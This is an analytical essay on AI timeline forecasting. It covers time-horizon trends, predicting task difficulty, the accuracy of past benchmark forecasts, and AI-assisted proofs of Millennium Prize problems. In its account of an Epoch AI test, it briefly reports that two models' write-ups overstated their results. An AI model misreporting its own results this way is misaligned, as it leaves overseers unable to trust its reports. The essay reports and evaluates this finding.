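A list of gaps can include only obstacles that someone has thought of. RE-Bench rewards careful engineering with mostly familiar methods. Critics object that human-level AI may need a new paradigm, a change as basic as the move to training large networks to predict text. In that case AI could take over the engineering without bringing the new paradigm much closer, and building an AI that can find new paradigms might itself require one.

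One of their examples is belief propagation, a method for updating many linked probabilities together. Judea Pearl worked it out in 1982, but computers of the 1960s could have run it, so it isn't obvious that faster programming or more computing would have led to it sooner. The example also supports the other side, because Robert Gallager had published the same algorithm in 1962 for correcting errors in transmitted messages. An AI that had read both literatures might have made the connection years before Pearl did.

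Lifland and Jurkovic's list includes a line for unknown gaps. Lifland's 80% interval for it runs from 1 to 30 months, which leaves a 10% chance that everything missing from the list would take more than 30 months at the pace of 2024. Someone with no idea how hard the missing breakthrough is might use a log-uniform prior from one month to a century, which puts that chance at 52%. Much of the dispute is about which probability is closer to the truth.

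Recent history weakly supports Lifland's number. Reasoning models were arguably a breakthrough, and they arrived in time to keep the trend going. Ge and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, arguing that a trend that has depended on breakthroughs lasts only as long as new ones arrive. Defenders of the method accept that it would be much less useful if progress depended on paradigm shifts that no benchmark trend can predict.

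### The forecasts up to November 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates back in 2025 and forward in 2026. In May 2025, after outside criticism, Lifland changed both the model that extends the time horizon and the one that uses benchmarks plus gaps. The first model's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the second's moved from December 2028 to March 2030. Most of the delay came from allowing for diminishing returns to software research.

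The group then switched to a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder, which is an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer*.

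In August the group stopped relying mainly on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that they don't know which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work because of AI. In their simplest model, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

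The target matters much less on this scale. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months. But the starting point is very uncertain. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for current uplift was 1.04, from a METR study, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4. With the other numbers unchanged, the wait is 44 months if uplift starts at 1.04 and 13 months if it starts at 4. The switch therefore moved much of the uncertainty from the end of the trend to its start, where better measurement could reduce it.

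METR's November report on Anthropic changed the forecasts again. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put progress at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

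They responded with several new extrapolations, this time to a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than the automated coder:

| What they extended | Result |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Software-research uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
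| Speed-up of research labour, as reported by staff | mid-2028 |
| The full AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

The authors forecast that this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

The agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it looks, because most of them extend the same recent burst of progress and several rely on reports from Anthropic or its staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) But METR compared the past year with the year and a half before it, and one fast year is little evidence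 that the next will also be fast.

Erdil warned in 2025 that extrapolators would badly underestimate AI, but by November 2026 these extrapolators expected much faster progress than his first-principles calculation had suggested. His warning applies best to people who extrapolate from a list of what AI can do. The AI Futures Project extrapolates the speed of AI research, and an error there could make its predicted dates too early as easily as too late.

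## Whether one scale of difficulty fits all tasks

A forecaster can have the right curve and doubling time and still be wrong by years about when AI will be able to do a distant task. Both describe tasks that people have already measured, so the forecast holds only if the distant task lies on the same scale of difficulty.

The capability scale and METR's scale of human working time are both based on the strong assumption that a model's chance of success depends only on how far its ability is above or below the task's difficulty. All models should then find the same tasks hard, and an improvement that helps with one task should help with the rest. If programming and scientific judgment are partly separate abilities, models could get better at one for years without getting much better at the other.

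### From web pages to new architectures

Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, is sceptical that one scale fits all tasks. He points out that software engineering ranges from making a web page to inventing transformers, the neural-network design behind today's language models. He sees no reason to think that learning to do the first is any known amount of progress towards the second.

He also doubts that time can serve as a common unit of difficulty, because tasks are hard in different ways. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to get through the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. Shovelling a canal across Mexico takes energy, factoring an enormous number takes computing, and talking a president into ending a war takes something different from either.

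There is also no obvious way to measure how long an invention takes. The inventor's hours don't include those of everyone who worked on the same problem and found nothing, and an engineer who already knows the answer can program it in a fraction of the time. A time horizon for inventing architectures would depend heavily on which hours the forecaster counted.

Scholl compares forecasting transformative AI from METR's tasks to forecasting the moon landing from Paleolithic canoeing records. This seems too harsh. Canoes and rockets have almost nothing in common, whereas the same model fixes bugs and proposes experiments, so some of what makes it better at one could carry over to the other. Scholl also concedes that odd proxies sometimes predict well, citing Raven's Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns.

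Some people who replied to his essay defend the trend as an observation that needs no theory. Researchers also can't explain from first principles why a language model's prediction errors track so many useful abilities, but they rely on the relationship anyway. Another person questions his test of whether horizons make sense for people. Working memory limits human thinking, but an AI with a vast working memory may have quite different limits, so a measure that fits AI well could fit people badly.

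Evidence from other kinds of work favours a weaker version of the single scale. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but at different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold difference is about ten doublings, or three years at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling. So even if AI improved equally fast at every kind of work, it could reach a given task length in one field three years after reaching it in another. The growth rate also varies between fields, as someone noted in reply to Scholl. One commenter thought METR's follow-up work raised the odds that time horizons apply across fields from even to perhaps two to one, but said it revealed almost nothing about when AI would gain the most important abilities.

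### Predicting difficulty from a description

For a task that no AI has tried, the forecaster needs some way to place it on the scale in advance. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tested how well a computer can do this from a written description. (A rollout is one complete attempt by an AI agent.)

They first worked out how hard 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks had actually been, using the results of 497 agents, each a language model in a particular harness. They gave every agent an ability θ and every task a difficulty β, and chose the values that best fitted

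chance of success = σ(θ − β)

This is the same capability scale, applied to individual tasks and without a separate slope for each benchmark. The difficulties were then rescaled within each benchmark, so that predicting which benchmarks are harder would not improve a predictor's score.

To make the predictions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each task's description and write out some reasoning about it. Five small open-weight models then went through that reasoning token by token. At each point a model gives every possible next token a probability p, and Krsteski and Meyer calculated the entropy

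H = −Σ p ln p

which measures how unsure the model is. It is zero if the model is certain of the next token, 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 4.6 if a hundred are. A simple formula combined these entropies with the disagreements between the models, the meaning and layout of the text, and some facts about the benchmark.

The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty. A value of 1 means the predicted order of the tasks was exactly right, and 0 means it was unrelated to the actual order.

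| Information used | New tasks from familiar benchmarks | Tasks from an unfamiliar benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Meaning of the reasoning text | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy according to one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Everything together | 0.399 | 0.225 |

In a slightly different run with somewhat higher correlations, the full predictor picked the harder of two tasks 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy varied so much across unfamiliar benchmarks that it was probably no help on some of them.

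Krsteski and Meyer warn that AUC, a more common measure, makes such predictors look much better. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. A predictor that assigns every task the same difficulty still scores 0.715, because good agents succeed more often than bad ones whatever the tasks are. Assigning every task its benchmark's average difficulty scores 0.806, even though this doesn't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

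The same measure gives some support to the idea of a single scale. With the fitted difficulties, AUC is 0.937, so one number per agent and one per task are enough to separate most successes from failures. That score is inflated because it was calculated on the data used in the fit. Still, the tasks on these benchmarks seem to fit on one scale fairly well once agents have tried them, though predicting a new task's position on it is much harder.

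Measuring difficulty by human completion time doesn't solve that problem either. On the 1,676 tasks with a human completion time, the rank correlation between that time and the time predicted from AI difficulty was only about 0.42.

Contamination and faulty tests or instructions can also affect how hard a task appears. The predictor rated two repairs to the Django web framework as equally hard, at almost exactly the average for their benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, but agents solved one 72% of the time and the other 9%. The first is a suspected case of contamination, meaning that models had probably seen the solution in training, and the instructions for the second left out necessary information. An OpenAI audit of 138 tasks that models often failed on this benchmark found material faults in the tests or instructions of 59% of them. When no model has solved a benchmark's last few tasks, a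 forecaster should check that they are possible before deciding that they need a breakthrough.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026), an earlier attempt at the same problem, predicted the difficulty of programming tasks better when it used the existing code, the tests and the correct solution as well as the task description. It can't establish whether these make a task hard or just reveal how hard it is. *Messier* (2026), which describes the collection of results that Krsteski and Meyer drew on, also reports slightly better predictions when the predictor is given the solution and the agent's environment as well as the instructions. Nobody has the solution to a task that is still undone, so forecasters have to predict the difficulty of the tasks they care about most without one of the more useful inputs.

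These methods are useful for building a benchmark. For 100 tasks, Krsteski and Meyer estimate that prediction needs about 4 million tokens, compared with 100 million for ten attempts at each task. The methods don't extend to distant tasks. If every agent fails a task, the results show that it is harder than the rest but not by how much, so they can't be used to train the predictor.

### Recording more than one feature

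The next step would be to describe each task by several features instead of one. A proposal from May 2026 lists four criteria that a feature should meet: people can measure it before AI can do the task, they can roughly estimate it for tasks they haven't measured, its trend is steady, and it explains most of what makes tasks hard. Human working time does well on the first three but probably fails the fourth.

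Price is another possible measure of difficulty, but it was a poor one in OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark. The benchmark consists of real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each labelled with the amount the client paid. Clients pay for what a result is worth, and a one-line repair to a checkout page can be worth a great deal.

The proposal's preferred feature is the total cost of having the task done now by people who use AI however they like. If an engineer paid $100 an hour spends ten hours and $200 of AI computing on a job, its difficulty is $1,200. This avoids having to find people willing to program for weeks without AI, and it can cover teams as easily as individuals. However, the same job gets cheaper as AI improves, so forecasters would need separate measurements for each period. Otherwise, they could mistake a falling cost for a change in the tasks.

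A longer list of features (working time, cost, value, how much help a person gave the AI) would probably explain more of the variation in difficulty, but it would be harder to use. Most people can roughly estimate what share of their work takes a day or more, but nobody can do that for a combination of eight features. A formula with eight inputs can also fit past results well and still forecast badly. It's also unclear which features to include. Ben Snodin graded METR's tasks on many factors and found AI's strengths hard to explain with simple ones.

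### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

Forecasters most often cite checkability to explain why some tasks are easier for AI than others. A task is checkable if someone can verify the result quickly and easily, for example by running tests on a program or having a computer check a proof. Such tasks might be easier for AI for at least three reasons, which have different consequences for a forecast.

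Tasks can be easier for AI when their results are easy to check, partly because reinforcement learning needs a quick way to recognise success. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to verify. An agent that can check its own work can also run the tests, see what failed and try again for days without asking anyone.

Scholl adds the third, which concerns the problems more than the AI. If people know exactly what would count as a solution, they usually understand the problem fairly well, so the solution tends to be closer to existing knowledge. He allows that famous conjectures are exceptions. AI has since settled some of these conjectures, which weakens his argument, because the solution to a conjecture can be fully checkable and still require new ideas.

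If training is the main cause, developers could close the gap by finding a way to reward good judgment, and hard-to-check work might then improve quickly. If Scholl's reason matters more, the problems themselves are harder, and a better reward won't make them easier.

The evidence is also biased toward checkable tasks, which evaluators prefer because they are easy to score. Benchmarks would therefore overstate AI's general ability even if nobody trained on them. One respondent to Scholl pointed out that METR found a similar trend on its messier and tidier tasks, which suggests the bias affects the level of measured ability more than its growth rate. Another answered that METR's messiest tasks weren't very messy.

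Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has made the boldest claim about the size of the effect, estimating in 2026 that time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. At that ratio, the 12 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February would become 240 hours, or six working weeks. Nearly all of METR's tasks are scored automatically, so even among tasks that a computer can mark, some seem to suit AI far better than others. The 20-fold figure is Greenblatt's judgment, not a measurement from timed tasks.

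### Tests of judgment and invention

In METR's November update, models did badly on tests of judgment, such as designing useful evaluations. Newsroom America reports that they also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation, and that they were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

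Choosing between research plans is a purer test of judgment, since nobody has to build anything. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a model write proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments the researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs of proposals with an agreed winner. They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these verdicts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

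If this kind of judgment were on the same scale as programming, newer models should do better at it. In a November rerun, Sarah Wang (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026) found that two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it. With 92 pairs, luck alone moves a score by about five points either way, and often by more, so this is weak evidence that models got worse and somewhat better evidence that they haven't improved much. Experts agree on only about three quarters of the pairs, though, so a model with excellent but unconventional taste would also score badly.

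Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to come up with a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's best method gave 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5's gave 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about the ability to invent.

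Checkability doesn't fully explain this result, because a training method has a clear numerical score. The models could measure how well they were doing and still didn't find the idea. But each measurement required an expensive experiment, so they couldn't try thousands of variations as they might with code. A clear score seems to help much less when it is slow or expensive to get. One human invention is also a small sample, and the people who found it presumably weren't the only ones looking.

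For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI graded six recent models on tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that asking them to check themselves wouldn't have helped much. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

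None of the models ever met the standard, so employee-level work is a distant task if difficulty is measured by pass rate. The same work is a near task if difficulty is measured by marks out of 100, because GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. A forecaster could extend a trend in the marks but not in the pass rate, and would still have to guess what mark corresponds to a pass.

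The 17-point difference is also hard to explain if a single number is supposed to describe each model's ability. Astra and Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they should have done about equally well if the index captured everything relevant. But Epoch AI marked the work by hand on a modest number of its own tasks, and tasks from another organisation might have reversed the order.

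### What agents do inside the AI companies

AI companies can measure how well agents do the jobs that researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and how long a person would have taken. It left out jobs with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several ranges of task length, so the improvement isn't confined to benchmarks.

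Agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the jobs that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers also gave agents little of the work that depends most on judgment. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of their own, but high-level planning still made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

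OpenAI announced in the same report that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This fits the figures on intervention, because a system that needs correcting twice a day can still finish a three-day task. However, it does not amount to a three-day time horizon in METR's sense.

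In a November follow-up, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports from OpenAI's figures that agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but that success depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of finished models. On a METR-style curve with a slope of 1, a drop from 79% to 25% success corresponds to a task 11 times as long. Some of that may be a real difference in length, since checking a training run is often quick. The rest would be difficulty that working time doesn't capture.

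### Comparing company figures with benchmarks

For his comparison with benchmark projections, Naam took OpenAI's figures from its November report and Google's from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. His ratios imply the following horizons at 80% success:

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | about 12 minutes | about 9 minutes |
| Projected for the matching model from its index score | 6.6 hours (33 times as long) | 6.2 hours (41 times) |
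| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 22 hours (111 times) | 17 hours (114 times) |
| Projected for the leading model on 1 September | 26.7 hours (133 times) | 26.7 hours (177 times) |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because it projects the horizon of the model that did the work. Most of the jump to the last row comes from comparing one model's work with a stronger model's projected score. Naam has no equivalent figures for Anthropic, which hasn't published data in the same detail. He also answers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead.

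The two horizons come from different tasks and from different methods of judging success and estimating how long people take. Some of these differences are large enough to explain much of the 33-fold gap, so the gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

One possible reason for the gap between OpenAI's and METR's figures is that they may measure different people's time. METR's horizons are for people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in METR's comparison on its own software. OpenAI describes its task lengths only as the time a human would take. If its classifier estimated times for a researcher who knows the code, OpenAI's 12 minutes would be between one and three and a half hours on METR's scale, and the gap would be between two- and sevenfold.

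Another objection, which Naam also discusses, is that some real requests are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that is in another team's system, or to find an effect that isn't there. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Suppose that 15% of the jobs in a company are impossible whatever their length, and that success on the others follows a curve with a slope of 1. To succeed at 80% of all jobs, an agent has to solve 94% of the possible ones. The impossible jobs therefore cut its 80% horizon by 75%, but its 50% horizon by only about 30%. If 20% of the jobs were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

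The gap seems to be smaller at 50% success. If agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon inside OpenAI is probably a little over two hours, about a twelfth of the 27 hours in METR's November update. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not be for the same model, and Udinmwen's figure may be based on a different definition of success from Naam's.

It also implies that the 50% horizon inside OpenAI is about 11 times the 80% horizon, whereas on METR's tasks the ratio is four to six. The success rate there therefore falls more gradually as jobs get longer. We would expect this if success in real work depended less on length and more on the kind of job, the quality of the instructions and whether the job can be done at all.

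Naam has a stronger case when he warns against reading benchmark horizons as the length of job that a company can leave to an agent unsupervised. The internal figures are the better guide for that decision, whatever the reason for the gap. But forecasting when AI will take over research requires knowing the reason, because neither a better model nor a person can complete an impossible request.

His finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the projections has a similar weakness. As agents improved during 2026, OpenAI's researchers gave them longer and more high-level jobs. If jobs of the same length also became harder, success rates in each band would have risen less than the agents' ability did. OpenAI could measure the difference by giving its newest agents the jobs researchers assigned in January.

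## How forecasts of near and distant tasks turned out

If Erdil is right that trends suit near tasks and mislead on distant ones, past forecasts should have been roughly right for near tasks and badly wrong for distant ones. By December 2026, enough forecasts had reached their target dates to check this. Forecasts of near tasks were more accurate, but mostly over periods of a year or less. The worst errors on distant tasks were in mathematics, where AI solved problems decades before researchers expected, but it isn't clear that those problems were distant.

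### Five benchmarks, one year ahead

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks over the coming year. Epoch AI later analysed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not a typical group.

The scores in brackets include o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024 and that some forecasters hadn't taken into account.

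| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by ten points on average. A forecast of no change from the latest scores would have missed by 30 points. The RE-Bench result is less certain than it looks because it comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and other models might have scored higher.

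The largest forecasting error was on Cybench. A few dozen people explained their forecasts, and some had thought the benchmark looked hard and hadn't extended its trend. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, because high scores would suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks.

On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters made the opposite mistake and predicted too high a score. They argued that companies were targeting the benchmark and that scores were on the steep part of the S-curve. Both points were reasonable, and Epoch AI is puzzled that the result wasn't closer to 90%. Faulty tasks probably account for only 5% to 10% of the benchmark. But together, all the models Epoch AI had tested could solve only 87% of the tasks, so a forecast of 88% for a single model left very little room for error.

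People who expected human-level AI before 2030 gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath than people who expected it later. But the two groups were about equally accurate over the whole survey, so skill at forecasting benchmarks is weak evidence that someone is right about distant AI. Epoch AI points out that people can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away if they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it.

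### The misses of 2026

Forecasts for 2026 did much worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of progress. In August 2025 he had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. He had been more optimistic than most of the experts on the same forecasting panel.

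Todd blames two mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last, so he often forecast halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that on a logarithmic scale a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, since both double the score. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

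When a trend may have changed, forecasting from the average of the old and new rates can guarantee a large error. Suppose a score of 10% has been rising by 0.5 logits a year and may now be rising by 2. In two years it will be 23% at the old rate and 86% at the new one. The average rate gives 58%, which is wrong by about 30 points whichever rate holds. A forecaster in this position would do better to report both outcomes, with a probability for each.

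The averaging explains why Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too low, but perhaps not why it was so far off. The best score rose by 0.78 logits during 2025 if measured from o3's 24%, and another year at that rate would have brought it only to 60%. The rise was 3.5 logits if measured from the 2% that models scored just before o3, and another year at that rate would have brought the score to 96%. So whether 2026 looks like a sharp acceleration or a continuation of the trend depends on whether the forecaster starts the line before or after o3's announcement.

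Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 in case the recent faster pace continued, and put a 60% chance on 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which could solve 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

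Her January forecast now looks better than her correction. METR's November figure for public models was up to 27 hours, but it came from a new and harder set of tasks, so it can be compared only roughly with either forecast. February's single noisy measurement was a weak reason to quadruple the forecast. Forecasts of the 80% horizon were more clearly wrong. Most people on Todd's panel expected it to be three hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached that in April.

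### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast to have erred in the other direction. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared each of its numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised this to about 75% in July. At 65%, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16.

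The grade depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Time horizons are harder still to grade because the published graph contained an error. They grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace the model was supposed to produce.

The scenario's worst benchmark forecast was that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

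Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period, but he relies on a figure of 70% to 90% from the AI Futures Project's own blog, so his verdict isn't an independent check. *AI 2027* describes the single course of events its writers thought most likely, which was earlier than their median dates, so it should run somewhat ahead of events more often than not.

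### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

Few people have recorded dated forecasts for tasks that AI couldn't do at all. The fullest early set comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts. Grace (2016) asked the public in March to suggest concrete tasks for the group's first survey. She wanted some that AI could nearly do and some that were very hard, and preferred tasks close to existing research projects. A running race for two-legged robots qualified, but an interpretive dance contest would have mixed too many skills.

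AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) lists the 32 tasks that went into the survey. The table compares the published median dates for five of them with events:

| Task | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | No robot was that fast by 2022 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time, from video of the screen | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but didn't play from video |
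| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | A DeepSeek model beat the top human score on the 2024 paper in 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals, and choose which to prove | about 2060 | AI was proving such theorems by 2026, mostly ones people had chosen |

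The surveyed researchers got the order wrong as well as the dates. They expected robots to master laundry 28 years before AI matched the best Putnam entrants, but AI reached the Putnam milestone first. Progress was generally slower than they expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. The forecasts were less accurate when AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

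Asking about each task separately may have contributed to the errors. A researcher might well picture a separate project for each task, with its own team and delays, but general-purpose language models learned to write essays, program and do mathematics at about the same time. Someone who replied to Grace suggested also asking when a single system could do several of the tasks.

### Two Millennium problems in one autumn

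The most striking failed forecast was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven unsolved problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had solved one. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers with papers at top conferences estimated in a December 2024 survey when AI would solve an open problem of this kind, and their median answer was about 2054.

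Other forecasters expected it sooner, but not in 2026. In late 2025, 230 people answering *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, collectively gave AI a 38% chance. A separate question (Metaculus, 2024) had a median of December 2035, though only 17 people answered it and it required a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

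On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to the problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that speed can grow without limit in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force. It did this by constructing a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it spins faster. A version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, confirmed the result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) ranked it well above any earlier proof by an AI.

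OpenAI had started a week earlier, on 1 September, when it set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and on some easier ones. About 100 agents working for 50 hours settled one of the easier questions, which concerned the Euler equations, a version of Navier–Stokes without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and had them share their most useful ideas. A group with around 10,000 agents working at once found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The Lean version took another 17 hours.

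The computing for this cost millions of dollars, excluding the cost of training the model, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The article also quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown on the attempt at all six problems: "We didn't expect it to solve any."

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who wrote in July 2025 that an AI proof was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon, but that the obstacles to AI research in mathematics might soon fall. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had produced a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the problem was no closer to a solution.

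Three months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He said he discovered it "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 of its modules compiled without an error.

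### Were these problems ever distant?

No AI had solved a Millennium problem when the researchers answered the survey, so solving one was a distant task by the usual test. But AI was already making measurable progress on many closely related tasks. Models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and got perfect scores in 2026. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years. Smithsonian Magazine lists two open problems that AI had helped to settle earlier in 2026: the Jacobian conjecture and a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

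Todd admits he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new insight. Someone who had assumed no gap and treated FrontierMath as a measure of how close AI was to research mathematics would have been much more accurate. Mathematics also suits AI because proofs can be checked.

People had also already done much of the work towards the Navier–Stokes solution. OpenAI's system used an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent almost a year building on the same approach, with heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that they had a breakthrough in mid-August. OpenAI denies having used their work, but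 says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped to train its models. The last step was therefore shorter than 90 years of failure suggested, which few AI researchers answering a survey could have known.

The wording of the question also matters. The researchers had to estimate when AI would first solve any problem of this kind, meaning the easiest one for AI, so a person who pictures one typical problem will give a date that is much too late. If each of six problems has an independent 10% chance of being solved by some date, the chance that at least one is solved by then is 47%.

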